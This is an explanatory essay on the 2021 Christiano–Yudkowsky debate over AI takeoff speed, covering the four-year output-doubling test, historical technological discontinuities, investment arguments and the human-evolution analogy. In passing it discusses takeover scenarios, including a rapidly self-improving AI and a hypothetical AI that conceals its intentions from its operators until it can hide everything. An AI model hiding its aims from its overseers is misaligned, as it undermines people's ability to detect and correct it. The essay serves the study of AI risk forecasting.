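# The 2021 Christiano–Yudkowsky debate on AI takeoff: historical trends against abrupt precedents

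## The 2021 conversations and the question in dispute

In September 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two prominent researchers on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, argued in a series of online chats about how AI would transform the world. Christiano expected AI to visibly speed up the world economy for several years before any system far surpassed people. Yudkowsky expected the economy to go on much as before until one system crossed some threshold, after which the end would come very fast. Researchers call this the question of takeoff speed, where takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having modest effects on the world to transforming it.

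*MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, an entry in a UC Berkeley competition for summaries, explains that people care about the dispute because the answer affects what they should work on. On its account, if takeoff is abrupt, the danger will look no more obvious shortly before it arrives than it does today, so the hard technical research should start now. If takeoff is gradual, the situation will have changed a great deal before the danger arrives, and work on governance and institutions becomes more valuable. Christiano had made a similar point in 2018, when he said that he was planning for a world in which everything was already going crazy, while others had in mind a world that looked like 2018, except that somebody was about to gain a decisive advantage.

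### The participants and the logs

Yudkowsky had co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want them to. By 2021 he thought the field had made almost no progress on it. Christiano had worked on alignment at OpenAI and founded his own non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, that year. Two other people matter for the takeoff debate: Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, and Carl Shulman of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford (affiliations from *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, the series' index page on the Effective Altruism Forum).

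The conversations began in early September, when Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, discussed the difficulty of alignment in channels that MIRI had created on the chat service Discord, with Nate Soares of MIRI moderating. Ngo asked Yudkowsky to respond to "Takeoff Speeds", an essay that Christiano had posted on his blog in February 2018. Yudkowsky did so live on 14 September, pasting in passages and typing his objections underneath for more than four and a half hours. Christiano joined at 22:15 with an offer to bet, and the two continued past midnight. The first half of the resulting log, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), is therefore a hostile commentary on the essay, and the second half is a conversation with Christiano.

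Yudkowsky admitted that the commentary was not calm. He also kept comparing the essay with the economist Robin Hanson's side of their 2008 debate. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected the AI revolution to be as gradual as the Industrial Revolution.

MIRI (2021) posted this first log on its blog on 22 November. Five more logs relate to takeoff, and MIRI lists their dates and subjects in its index of the series.

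| Chats | Main participants | Published | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–15 September 2021 | Yudkowsky, Christiano | 22 November 2021 | The essay "Takeoff Speeds", then a live debate |
| 20–21 September 2021 | Christiano, Cotra, Yudkowsky | 25 November 2021 | What each man's view predicts; computing power against new designs |
| 21–22 September 2021 | Shulman, Yudkowsky | December 2021 | Extrapolating trends; AI's economic effects |
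| 22–24 September 2021 | Christiano, Cotra, Yudkowsky | December 2021 | Whether early prototypes have little impact; concrete predictions |
| 23 September–2 October 2021 | Open discussion among many participants | December 2021 | General rules for forecasting technology |
| 19 October–27 November 2021 | Christiano, Yudkowsky | 23 February 2022 | A new Atari-playing program; near-term predictions; human evolution |

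The logs form one continuing argument. Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky resume the discussion from the September night. *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress* follows up on that discussion, and Christiano and Yudkowsky finish their own exchange in the autumn, with comments from Ngo and others.

Rob Bensinger edited and posted the series, according to *2021 MIRI Conversations*, its page on the Alignment Forum. His edits were light. The preface to the first log, between Ngo and Yudkowsky, lists corrected typos, a handful of reworded sentences, some reordered messages and the removal of a few people's names. The logs are still raw, and some passages are hard to read.

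In that preface Yudkowsky also asks readers to report what he replied rather than announce what his "main" argument is, since what he says depends on where the other person is stuck. The request is reasonable for the takeoff logs in particular. Much of what he wrote on 14 September responds to someone else's paragraphs in the order that person set, and his silence on a point there does not mean he agreed with it.

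### Takeoff and the four-year test

"Takeoff" was vaguely defined before Christiano tried to make it precise. AI Impacts, a project that gathers evidence on the future of AI, describes it as AI's change from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one, and adds that the criteria for when this has happened are generally ambiguous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had classified takeoffs by duration in *Superintelligence*: decades or centuries for slow, months or years for moderate, and minutes to days for fast.

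Christiano's essay defined slow takeoff by world output, the total value of what the world produces in a year, instead of by duration. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. He likewise expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling. He chose output because faster growth is one simple consequence of very powerful AI and a reasonable indicator of its other effects, such as military advantage.

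If output doubles in *n* years at a steady annual growth rate *g*, then (1 + *g*)ⁿ = 2, so *g* = 2^(1/*n*) − 1. For a four-year doubling, *g* is about 19%.

| Steady growth per year | Time for world output to double |
|---|---|
| 3% | about 23 years |
| 5% | about 14 years |
| 9% | 8 years |
| 19% | 4 years |
| 41% | 2 years |
| 100% | 1 year |

The essay uses 3% as the ordinary rate of world growth, while Yudkowsky, from memory, put the current rate at 5%. At either rate, a four-year doubling would be well outside modern experience, since 3% annual growth raises output by less than 13% in four years. So even the "slow" scenario involves an economic upheaval. Christiano expected AI that was "merely very powerful" to bring growth of perhaps 50% a year, and incredibly powerful AI to follow some years later. That gap of years would make his slow takeoff a moderate one on Bostrom's scale.

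A slow takeoff might not feel slow to people living through it. The LessWrong discussion *A slow takeoff might still look fast* works through a simple case in which AI can do anything human workers do, so total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose AI output triples every year while human output stays at 100. The first one-year doubling comes when AI output grows from 100 to 300, which raises the total from 200 to 400. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was a little over 1 and the total was about 101. The total therefore nearly doubled in those four years, and a little ordinary growth in human output would make up the difference, so the case passes the test for slow takeoff.

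But the growth rates in those four years are roughly 2%, 7%, 20% and 50%, followed by 100% the next year. The first year would seem normal to someone living through it. If AI output grows much faster than threefold a year, the one-year doubling comes before any four-year doubling is complete, and takeoff is fast. In this model, the growth rate of AI output alone determines whether takeoff is slow or fast, and a rate that most people would call explosive still counts as slow.

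### What "slow" leaves open

The name has caused confusion ever since. Raemon (2024), in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, complained that people will predictably hear it as a claim that powerful AI is a long way off, and proposed "smooth" and "sharp" instead. But the test specifies no date. As Yudkowsky pointed out to Christiano, world output could begin a four-year doubling in 2025 or in 2055, and either would satisfy the test.

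Evidence about dates can still affect the forecast. Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano's prediction would change if all hell broke loose in 2025. Christiano answered that he would have been wrong if this meant a Dyson sphere (a structure built around a star to capture its energy) rather than things merely feeling crazy. He said that some important assumptions behind his forecast would have failed and that he would no longer trust it much.

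The speed of takeoff also doesn't decide whether people survive it. Christiano wrote in his essay that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI at an accelerating pace, seemed very likely to him. His claim was about what the world would look like before then. Yudkowsky could imagine the test favoring Christiano, but this did not comfort him. In a scenario he described, a group uses a persuasive language model on Twitter to talk voters in a few rich countries into open borders and more house-building. World output doubles over four years, but "EVERYONE STILL DIES" because somebody then builds the AI that ends the world.

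Yudkowsky objected to the word "slow" for a different reason than Raemon did. Christiano had written that slow takeoff seems to mean a larger impact on the world, sooner, and Yudkowsky called this phrasing disingenuous. Christiano was counting back from the arrival of superintelligence, an AI far above human ability, and he thought AI would have large effects well before that point. But people who hold the slow view usually also expect those effects to come at a later calendar date. The two sides also can't use the arrival of superintelligence as a shared reference date, because when it becomes reachable depends on how machine intelligence grows, which is what they dispute. In Yudkowsky's graph, the slow curve starts a little before the fast one peaks, climbs gently and reaches its height afterwards. Christiano's statement is right if the date of superintelligence is held fixed, while Yudkowsky's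 objection is right if one counts from 2021.

Yudkowsky also objected to the essay's description of his view, in which growth jumps from 3% a year to 3,000% without passing through 30%. He expected growth to stay at about 5% and then everyone to fall over dead within seconds, with no statistician ever recording 3,000%. He argued that world output tends to return to its trend after a shock, but that an AI able to build its own molecular machinery could depart from the trend with nothing to push it back. He was still willing to argue the point on Christiano's terms. If a few days in which AI consumes the solar system could count as the first one-year doubling, he was confident that no four-year doubling would come before it. Christiano's test therefore distinguishes their views, but an economy growing at 3% or 5% does not, since both men expected that growth for as long as AI remained weak.

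The word "foom", used throughout the logs, means very rapid self-improvement by an AI system, ending far above human ability. In one scenario Yudkowsky sketched, somebody gets all the parts that a general intelligence needs working together on a computer. Unlike a human brain, this system can be made a hundred times larger by running it on a hundred times as many chips, and it can run some of its thoughts ten thousand times as fast. It then has more brainpower than went into designing it, and designs something smarter. Foom is one mechanism that could produce a fast takeoff. Yudkowsky offered others and warned against treating any single scenario as the basis for his whole view.

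Christiano also expected AI to speed up AI research. After the field's pace first doubled, he thought it would double again perhaps six months later and a third time three months after that. But he saw no reason for the process to skip its early, slower stages.

### Reference classes and discontinuities

A reference class is the set of past cases that someone considers similar enough to a new case to help predict it. A family that wants to know how long a new kitchen will take can look at how long other people's kitchens took. If their house is two hundred years old, building work of any kind in old houses may be a better guide, and the two classes can lead to very different estimates. Much of the 2021 argument was about which reference class to use for AI. Gradualists such as Christiano expect AI's usefulness and impact to rise in small steps that past trends help to predict, and they look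 to technologies that many people compete to improve. Yudkowsky complained that the essay never defended this choice and that it set aside each awkward case, from human evolution to the first nuclear reactor, as belonging to some other class.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) supplies the usual measure of whether a past case was abrupt. It defines a discontinuity as a jump above a past trend, and measures its size by the number of years by which the progress came early. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new invention now takes it to 800. That 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the old rate but took only five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. A real example is the first non-stop transatlantic flight. Passenger crossings had gradually become faster as ships improved, and the flight increased their speed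 by more than a century of progress at the earlier pace.

The measure depends on the curve drawn through the earlier points. The *Great Eastern*, a giant nineteenth-century steamship, was about 400 years ahead of its time on an exponential curve, but only 11 to 13 years ahead on a hyperbolic curve, which allows for a growth rate that rises over time. People who fit different curves can therefore disagree about whether the ship was a sudden jump.

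Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed that weaker AI systems would come before the strongest ones. Christiano held that a slightly weaker system would have almost as large an effect, so somebody would build and use it years earlier. Yudkowsky held that a system could have nearly all of its successor's technology but hardly any of its effect.

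## Christiano's case from historical trends and competition

Christiano thought somebody would build the weaker system years earlier because it would be profitable. In an example from his essay, which he and Yudkowsky argued over on the first night, one investor can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for another investor to raise half that sum and train an AI that could transform the world without taking it over, because that AI would have earned six months of absurd profits. The essay makes the same argument about military power. A rival could have spent less, sooner, and used a fairly large advantage to seize what the later builder owns.

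### How competition removes the easy gains

The full argument goes like this:

1. A slightly worse AI is nearly as useful as the best one.
2. Usefulness attracts money, so people invest heavily well before AI reaches its full power.
3. Engineers make the cheap, large improvements first, and further improvements cost more.
4. By the time AI matters greatly, many competitors are chasing the small improvements that remain, and no single project can leap far ahead.

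The claim that a slightly worse AI is nearly as useful depends on what engineers are trying to improve. Christiano thought that a feature nobody is trying to improve can change abruptly as a by-product of something else, and he explained the sudden rise of human intelligence this way. But AI designers will be trying to make their systems useful from the start. If a general ability to learn any task helps a lot, they will build it in as early as they can, even if it makes the system slower or more expensive, so it will first appear in a weak form.

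Christiano accepted that a single project can improve suddenly. Yudkowsky described an AI system that only starts working once somebody tells its builders about batch normalization, a technique that makes neural networks easier to train. Christiano thought this would happen all the time, but not to the best system in a field, because the leaders would already have found the easy tricks. He thought problems that had received little investment were easier to make progress on, and he explained DeepMind's success at Go by saying that a large laboratory had taken over a problem from individual programmers. He expected no such opportunity in AI as a whole, because spending would grow until the supply of skilled workers was the main limit.

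The argument therefore depends on spending rising early and fairly steadily. Christiano said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if the world went from having spent $100 billion on research in total to spending $1 trillion in a single year. The argument also depends on people building the first version of a technology while it is still too weak to matter, so that its value grows as they improve it. If nobody builds it until even a first version would be a very big deal, its arrival is a shock. Christiano thought people generally build it somewhat before that point. His example was Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, whose first demonstration he considered almost useless.

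Christiano also compares a technology's value with the cost of the research behind it. He is surprised when the value is far greater than the cost, but not when it is much less, or even when it is ten times the cost in a case somebody picked because it worked well. He gave examples in the comments under the log. If people spend $1 billion a year developing something and its profits then jump from nothing to $1 billion a year, he is not that surprised. The "crazy part" would be somebody spending $1 billion and then taking in $100 billion a year, let alone spending $100 million and taking over the world. He would also be surprised if an industry that spent $10 trillion a year on research went from $1 trillion to $10 trillion of revenue in one year, unless the world was already growing extremely fast.

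The rule therefore allows a product to appear suddenly unless its value far exceeds the money invested in it. In that case, the prospect of a hundredfold return should have led someone to build a worse version earlier.

Christiano argued that if an AI that ends the world could come out of nowhere, products earning $100 billion a year should too. Yudkowsky doubted that the record of products was much of a guide to such an AI, because he thought regulation would keep products from appearing that suddenly. He said the company that ends the world could use the same technology to make a true self-driving car, but the world would end a few years before the car was approved. If he is right, revenue from AI could rise smoothly until the world ends, and nothing before then would break Christiano's rule.

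The next day Yudkowsky attacked the assumption that investors find the right path in time. The investor Peter Thiel holds that people innovate only if they believe in secrets, meaning things that can be found out but that few people know yet. Yudkowsky argued that Christiano's world has no such secrets about AI. Every powerful actor would know which line of research leads to the strongest systems and how much it will pay, so nobody could spend $1 billion on computing power for it before somebody else had spent $100 million. Yudkowsky had written fiction about a world like this, in which factories for mRNA vaccines are ready before a pandemic because somebody has calculated the profit, but he said that Earth is not such a world.

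This objection seriously weakens the inference that useful techniques will attract money. Investors can put a great deal into AI while very little goes to the piece that matters most. Christiano answered on the first night that a technique that helps with general problem-solving should also help with the things people already do with machine learning, since "it's all the same stuff". If so, people looking for profit would find it. Yudkowsky conceded that the path to powerful AI might run through work that investors were already rushing to fund, but he considered this one possibility among several and thought Christiano had to show how he knew it was true.

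They also disagreed about how long a company can keep its lead once there is money in a field. Christiano estimated that the chip designer Nvidia was selling its processors at a tenfold markup, which Yudkowsky called a "pretty un-Paul-ish state of affairs". Christiano replied that Nvidia had historically sold few of these chips, especially outside gaming, so rivals had little to gain by catching up. He predicted that the markup would shrink and that Nvidia would fall relative to other companies exposed to AI. He had made the same bet over the previous year and lost, because his semiconductor shares rose 50% while Nvidia rose 70%. He also admitted that he had wrongly expected Google to compete harder for the machine-learning market. Nvidia's growth since then has made his prediction about the company look worse. But a company can stay ahead of its rivals for years without its products ever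 jumping above their own trend, so Nvidia's lead is stronger evidence against rivals catching up quickly than against steady progress.

### Innovations and industries

A week later Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky found a compact way to describe the disagreement. Yudkowsky asked whether powerful AI would be more like an innovation or more like a performance measure for an entire large industry, and Christiano accepted the distinction. For Christiano, an innovation starts small. Few people work on it because the early versions aren't worth much, so it may improve in leaps. The Wright brothers' plane, for example, had to get much better before it was important. As an innovation becomes valuable, it attracts people and money and turns into an industry, where progress comes from many small improvements.

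Christiano mentioned the law of large numbers here. If a year's progress is the sum of *n* independent improvements of similar size, its relative variation shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. Progress in a field with a hundred improvements a year will vary about a tenth as much, in relative terms, as progress in a field with one. But this doesn't hold if a single improvement is far larger than the rest, which Yudkowsky thought could happen in AI.

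Christiano expected AI to develop like early computers, modern semiconductors, airplanes, rockets, cars, trains, factories, solar panels, genome sequencing "or basically anything else". He thought Yudkowsky was saying that AI would be like nuclear weapons, which Christiano considered the most extreme plausible case. He recognized that Yudkowsky would instead say that AI will resemble all the historical technologies, and that takeoff will be fast for that reason.

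Christiano thought deep learning, the training of large neural networks, was already "an absolutely stereotypical industry". It had earlier produced prototypes that quickly changed people's views, above all the image-recognition network AlexNet. By 2021 the advances were bigger but less surprising, and they were helping companies raise tens of billions of dollars. Increasingly, a modest increase in model size would have brought the same gains as a new design. He thought that even transformers, the design behind modern language models, were only about threefold ahead of a well-maintained LSTM, an older design. Yudkowsky had not examined this figure and was skeptical. Christiano saw "a long slog" in translation, self-driving cars and image recognition. He saw big jumps only in areas where few people worked, and those jumps usually stopped at levels that were not very important.

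Christiano added that the roadmap was becoming clear to more people, though not yet as clear as in semiconductors. Yudkowsky said he hadn't imagined there was a roadmap to artificial general intelligence (AGI) at all. Both could be right, since researchers can know how to get better translation next year without knowing what would give a machine general intelligence.

### How often technologies jump

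AI Impacts began checking the historical premise years before the debate. Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* reported that the project was offering between $50 and $500 for strong historical examples of abrupt technological change. The researchers also searched online and drew on their own knowledge. At the time, they had two large examples, nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors.

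For each candidate, AI Impacts looked for a quantity with a historical record, such as the amount of cotton one person could gin in a day. The researchers recorded jumps equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and classed jumps of at least a hundred years as large. They used their judgment to decide whether a jump was robust, meaning that the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point fell well outside any plausible continuation of it. The survey examined 38 trends in about 21 areas.

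| Size of jump | Jumps found | Trends with at least one | Share of the 38 trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10 years | 88 | 20 | 53% |
| 100 years or more | 39 | 15 | 39% |
| More than 10 years, robust | 20 | 16 | 42% |
| 100 years or more, robust | 14 | 12 | 32% |

The 88 jumps came from 63 events, because one event can cause jumps in several trends. Only ten events caused a jump that was both large and robust.

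A third of the trends had a large, robust jump, but the researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain one, so AI Impacts treats its results as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends. On the other hand, the survey covered some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps in the rest. The one-third share also refers to long periods, in some cases thousands of years. In an average trend, only 1.4% of new data points made a large, robust jump, though those points accounted for 14% of the trend's total progress.

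Another estimate of the base rate was higher. A commenter who had worked on the AI Impacts survey compared its findings with the list of technologies in the LessWrong post *a prior for technological discontinuities*. The survey had covered eight of the technologies listed and found jumps in three, all large and robust. Leaving out one technology that the post rated as doubtful gives three in seven, or about 42%. The commenter thought this suggested that 32% was too low, but that the true base rate was substantially lower than 42%. Some entries were whole categories, such as robotics, and a category counted as discontinuous if anything within it had jumped.

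The ten events matter more to Christiano's argument than the totals, because his claim is about value and many of the survey's measures are physical ones like height and speed. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) describes several record-breakers that were of little use. The giant steamship *Great Eastern* apparently never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. Germany's Paris Gun, built in the First World War, shot shells 25 miles into the air when the previous record was around one mile, but the shells carried little and the gun could only reliably hit something the size of a city. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was 2,085 years ahead of the trend for sending a short message. It worked for about a month and took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for any message of more than about 1,400 words. All three fit Christiano's picture of a leap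 on one measure that is worth much less than its size suggests. Even nuclear weapons, about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy for their weight, did not clearly make explosives more cost-effective, though AI Impacts considers the evidence weak.

The second telegraph cable fits his argument less well. It took another eight years, and Grace attributes most of the delay to a lack of support. She suggests that the persistence of one man, Cyrus Field, may have brought fast transatlantic communication forward by years. If usefulness reliably attracts investment, a technology that people had already celebrated in the streets should rarely go short of money for much of a decade.

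Some jumps came from steady progress that crossed a threshold. In 1919 the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic was about four times as fast as the quickest liners. Planes had been improving for sixteen years, but they couldn't compete on this route until they could fly about 1,600 miles non-stop. If the Wright brothers' first plane had been able to fly that far, it would have been only about six years of progress ahead of the ships. Intercontinental missiles caused a similar jump in 1957. A missile that is unpowered for most of its flight must travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic at all, so the first one to cross was bound to be far faster than any plane. Grace points out that someone tracking the speed of rockets could have predicted this jump. That supports Christiano's case if forecasters know which trend to watch. Someone tracking only the record for crossing the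 Atlantic would have had no warning, which is closer to the situation Yudkowsky feared.

The technologies on Christiano's own list fit his case fairly well. Aircraft speed records between 1903 and 1976 contain only one jump of more than ten years, a 19-year jump in 1956. The survey found none in telecommunications bandwidth, and AlexNet did not produce one in image recognition either, though there were only two years of earlier contest results to compare it with. But a trend can also change slope. From 1956 the airspeed record rose by 129 miles per hour a year on average, compared with 16 before. Book production in Western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years soon after it. A forecaster who extended the old trend would have been further off every year, even if the first departure from it was small.

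The survey also leaves out first successes on measures that start from zero, a kind of case that Yudkowsky cared about. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* calls the base rate of large discontinuities low, but it deals with these cases separately. Any first success is infinitely many years ahead of a flat line at zero, so every measure that starts there has one such jump. Excluding these jumps makes sense for estimating how often ongoing trends jump. But Yudkowsky's examples of the first powered flight and the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction are both cases of this kind, so the low base rate is weak evidence against his use of them.

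### Smooth graphs and late markets

Yudkowsky suspected that the smoothness came partly from the choice of graphs, and told Christiano that people who like smooth graphs can find industries that have them. Christiano denied picking his cases, saying that he and others had looked at all the examples they could find. He asked for any technology other than nuclear weapons with the kind of sudden impact that Yudkowsky expected from AI. The AI Impacts survey partly supports Christiano, since its researchers looked for jumps rather than smooth trends. A commenter raised a similar suspicion in a LessWrong discussion of the atomic bomb, *observed patterns around major technological advancements*, objecting to people who make historical discontinuities disappear by choosing the time window and metric to fit a narrative.

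In the September logs, Christiano and colleagues argue over a forecast that shows how hard it is to judge such choices. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec estimated that a humanlike computer would need to perform 10 trillion operations a second. If the trend in computing power continued, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that level before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Yudkowsky thought Moravec was right about the computers but wrong about everything he derived from them, because he had left out the algorithms AI would need. Christiano and Cotra read the book as predicting human-level AI around 2030, when the hardware would be cheap. On that reading, Moravec might still turn out to be one of the most accurate forecasters of his time. Christiano considered trend extrapolation extraordinarily reliable compared with other kinds of forecasting. Yudkowsky thought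 the ambiguity was the problem, because people look back, find a trend line that matches what happened, and decide that it would have made sense to use that line all along.

He did accept one smooth trend, world output, as a natural choice, but his explanation for its smoothness doesn't help Christiano. World output sums more things than almost any other figure, and production goes through many stages, so when one stage improves greatly, the others still limit the total. For example, if an industry makes up 2% of world output and AI cuts its costs by 90%, the direct saving is only 1.8% of output. A smooth total can therefore hide large jumps in its parts. Christiano's rule of surprise is less exposed to this objection than his four-year test, because it applies to single products.

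Yudkowsky's remaining example came from that week's news. On 20 September 2021, financial markets were falling over the troubles of Evergrande, a Chinese property developer, though he had been reading about those troubles for several weeks. He thought markets should also have priced in Covid, and before that the trouble in mortgages, earlier than they did. Far more people can trade shares than can enter the semiconductor or AI business. If even share prices react late and swing wildly, he asked, why should AI's economic impact come early and smoothly because investors saw it coming?

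Christiano replied the next day that the market had fallen 1.5% between Friday's close and Tuesday's opening, after drifting down 2.5% over the previous two weeks. He told readers to draw whatever lesson they wanted. Yudkowsky answered that a 2% move was close to noise and that he had meant the wider swings around Evergrande. By Christiano's figures, the market as a whole lost more in the two weeks before the supposed shock than during it, so it was a poor example of a late reaction.

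Covid is a better example, but share prices reacted only weeks or months late. Yudkowsky's scenario needs a much larger failure, in which investors overlook a line of research worth at least a hundred times its cost until somebody has finished the work. Christiano's argument requires only that one investor with enough money pay for the weaker version first. But very few people can fund a frontier AI project, and Field spent eight years trying to get a second cable across the Atlantic.

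## Yudkowsky's case from abrupt precedents

Christiano's investor pays for the weaker version of a technology because he expects it to be nearly as useful as the final one. Yudkowsky thought this part of the argument was wrong. He complained in his commentary on "Takeoff Speeds" (in Yudkowsky and Christiano) that the essay kept relying on the intuition that a precursor with 95% of a later system's technology should have at least 10% of its impact. He said that the history of startups, and of the world, had many cases where this was false, and that he had trouble thinking of a clear case where it was true.

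### Precursors with most of the technology

Yudkowsky thought a system's abilities could jump abruptly as its technology improved, and its effect on the world could jump abruptly as its abilities improved. A system with 19 of the 20 critical insights needn't have 95% of the final system's ability. He pointed to the Go program AlphaGo, which added little to existing AI techniques but broke the trend in playing strength.

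A slightly weaker ability can also be worth almost nothing. An AI that wants to act against its operators' wishes but can hide only 95% of what its actions mean will do nothing, to avoid getting caught. An AI that can hide everything can act, even if it arrives only two hours later. Other improvements have little effect because something else limits the result. Yudkowsky said that people could already design a vaccine in a day and that the rest of the delay was bureaucratic, so an AI that did it in an hour would change very little.

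As a rough calculation, suppose impact rose as a fixed power *k* of the technology. The precursor would then have 0.95^*k* of the final system's impact, which falls below a tenth only when *k* reaches about 45. Ordinary increasing returns are far less steep than that, so Yudkowsky's cases need some kind of threshold, or a missing part without which the other parts do very little.

When Christiano joined the chat that night, he said he had no strong view about precursors "containing 90% of the technology"; his claim was about what earlier systems could do. If the AI that ends the world could foom in a day, he expected that another AI, years earlier, could have foomed in a month. This makes his position harder to refute with examples, because a precursor that had most of the parts but did nothing isn't enough to refute it. In a good counterexample, no earlier system does nearly the same job,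 and the final step comes too quickly for anybody to profit from a weaker version.

Amazon doesn't meet this standard. Yudkowsky asked which earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has 10% of Amazon's market value. There may not be one, but a shop's value depends heavily on whether customers already use it, so a near-copy can be worth little even if its ideas are good. Amazon was also its own precursor, having started as an online bookseller and grown for decades. The example shows that rivals with similar ideas can get very unequal rewards, but it doesn't show a sudden impact. Yudkowsky partly accepted this later in the commentary, writing that whole industries, unlike single companies, do sometimes make money on the way to their most important technology.

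Bitcoin is a better example. Yudkowsky asked for an earlier paper that had all but one of the ideas of Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, and that had led to a currency with a tenth of Bitcoin's transactions a year before it. He explained the gap by saying that e-gold, an earlier digital currency, was already illegal, so making a version 10% better was pointless. Somebody had to invent a currency that could hold off the regulators for long enough to grow. The threshold in this case came from the environment, and Yudkowsky thought much of the economy worked the same way, with no reward for cleverness until there was enough of it to get around the rules. But Bitcoin still took years to grow from a curiosity into something worth a trillion dollars, which fits Christiano's expectation that a technology's first version comes well before it is a big deal.

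### Human evolution

Yudkowsky put much more weight on the comparison between chimpanzees and humans. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but less than a tenth of our impact on the environment. Other primates don't drive cars with only ten times a human's accident rate, and chimpanzees don't build spaceships that get a tenth of the way to the Moon.

Yudkowsky argued that natural selection shaped human brains for tasks such as chipping flint handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting other humans. The same brains later proved able to handle the physics, chemistry and metallurgy of a nuclear plant, although none of our ancestors had ever gained anything from being good at those subjects. Selection can't have added very many genes since our common ancestor with chimpanzees, so he concluded that some fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like brain must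 give it abilities across a huge number of fields at once. If such a change exists for brains, he argued, the space of possible AI designs contains something similar, and AI developers could come across it.

Christiano answered that human intelligence rose suddenly as a by-product, because evolution, unlike AI development, wasn't aimed at making anything useful. In the comments under the log, he added that evolution also lacks actors who think ahead, and his argument about investment depends on such actors.

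He put a limit on how much evidence the human case could provide, which is easier to follow in symbols. Let *H* be the hypothesis that intelligence is unlike other technologies and tends to jump, and let *S* be Christiano's story about evolution's goals. If *S* is true, a jump in usefulness is likely even if *H* is false. The probability of the jump without *H* is then at least roughly P(*S*), so seeing the jump can multiply the odds on *H* by at most about 1/P(*S*). The limit is a doubling for someone who gave *S* a 50% chance beforehand, and a tenfold increase for someone who gave it 10%.

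Yudkowsky replied that theories used to explain away the few awkward data points often don't have very high prior probabilities. That is a fair general warning, but the explanation here isn't far-fetched, since natural selection favors surviving offspring rather than the ability to build nuclear plants. A prior of 50% seems reasonable, which would make the human example only modest evidence that intelligence tends to jump.

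Yudkowsky's better reply was that Christiano was arguing from ignorance. Engineers will work differently from evolution, so the result may be different, but it doesn't follow that it will be smooth. In his view, Christiano had set evolution aside and gone back to smoothness as the default, instead of working out how evolution's effort translated into ability and adjusting that curve for engineers. Yudkowsky granted that the curve should "look at least somewhat different" when people are trying to build general intelligence on purpose. He thought MuZero, a program that learned many Atari games, and the language model GPT-3 already had a strange, shallow kind of generality that no animal ever had.

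Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed less here than their tone suggests. Yudkowsky called it "very plausibly true" that general ability would first appear in a system weaker than a human, but he denied that such a system would take years to become dangerous. Its developers might see an exciting result and give it a hundred times as much computing power. It might also start with skills that early humans lacked, such as writing code or playing Go at a superhuman level after a day of playing against itself.

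### Whether the human brain needed a new design

A week later, Cotra asked Yudkowsky how his view of AI would change if the difference between chimpanzees and humans came mostly from brain size. He said that would be "a pretty different world". Intelligence would be less scary if evolution had kept enlarging brains and getting predictable gains in ability. Developers could then see how ability rose with size and roughly predict what the next size would do, which they couldn't do if the gains depended on a missing insight.

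Christiano guessed that the difference between humans and chimpanzees was mostly brain size, or at least changes that usually come with it. He argued that chimpanzees are already extraordinarily smart compared with other animals, so whatever makes humans special had probably begun before the two lines split (Christiano and colleagues). Brain size had also been growing faster and faster in both primates and birds. He extrapolated from the effect of brain size among humans and estimated that a chimpanzee would score about four standard deviations below the human average, equivalent to an IQ of 40. He thought this roughly matched the real gap, allowing for some adaptations to culture. Yudkowsky objected that people with an IQ of 40 have mostly suffered some kind of damage, so they are poor evidence of what a smaller healthy brain could do.

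Yudkowsky's own evidence came from large animals. Elephant brains weigh three to four times as much as ours, and a big dinosaur could have fed a bigger brain with a smaller share of its food than an early human needed. He asked why these animals didn't become intelligent first if size were enough. Christiano replied that elephants have big brains mostly to operate big bodies, and he and Cotra thought elephants had far fewer synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Yudkowsky answered that an animal with such a large head should have been able to add synapses easily. Christiano then pointed out that birds are clever with very small brains, yet primates never evolved brains that efficient. He argued that if something didn't evolve, that is poor evidence that it wouldn't have worked. He still admitted that the large animals were a modest point against him.

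Later in the exchange, Yudkowsky said he was very confident that early humans and their relatives had better brain "algorithms" than dinosaurs. He also expected, less confidently, that brain circuitry had changed in many ways after the split from chimpanzees. His argument about AI depends more on this second claim, since chimpanzees are his example of a precursor with 95% of the technology. An improvement spread over the tens of millions of years between dinosaurs and apes would look more like the long accumulation Christiano described.

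They also disagreed about whether anyone could have predicted the rise of humans. Yudkowsky imagined an observer who trusted smooth trends and who, five million or one million years ago, would have dismissed the idea that brains could overtake evolution. Even 20,000 years ago, this observer would have said that humans could still eat only what their surroundings offered, and that their handaxes didn't compare with livers and wasp stings. Christiano thought that by then an observer would have seen brains and culture changing faster and faster, and would have expected something enormous within tens of thousands of years. Yudkowsky doubted that he could have predicted this himself without having seen the future or other planets.

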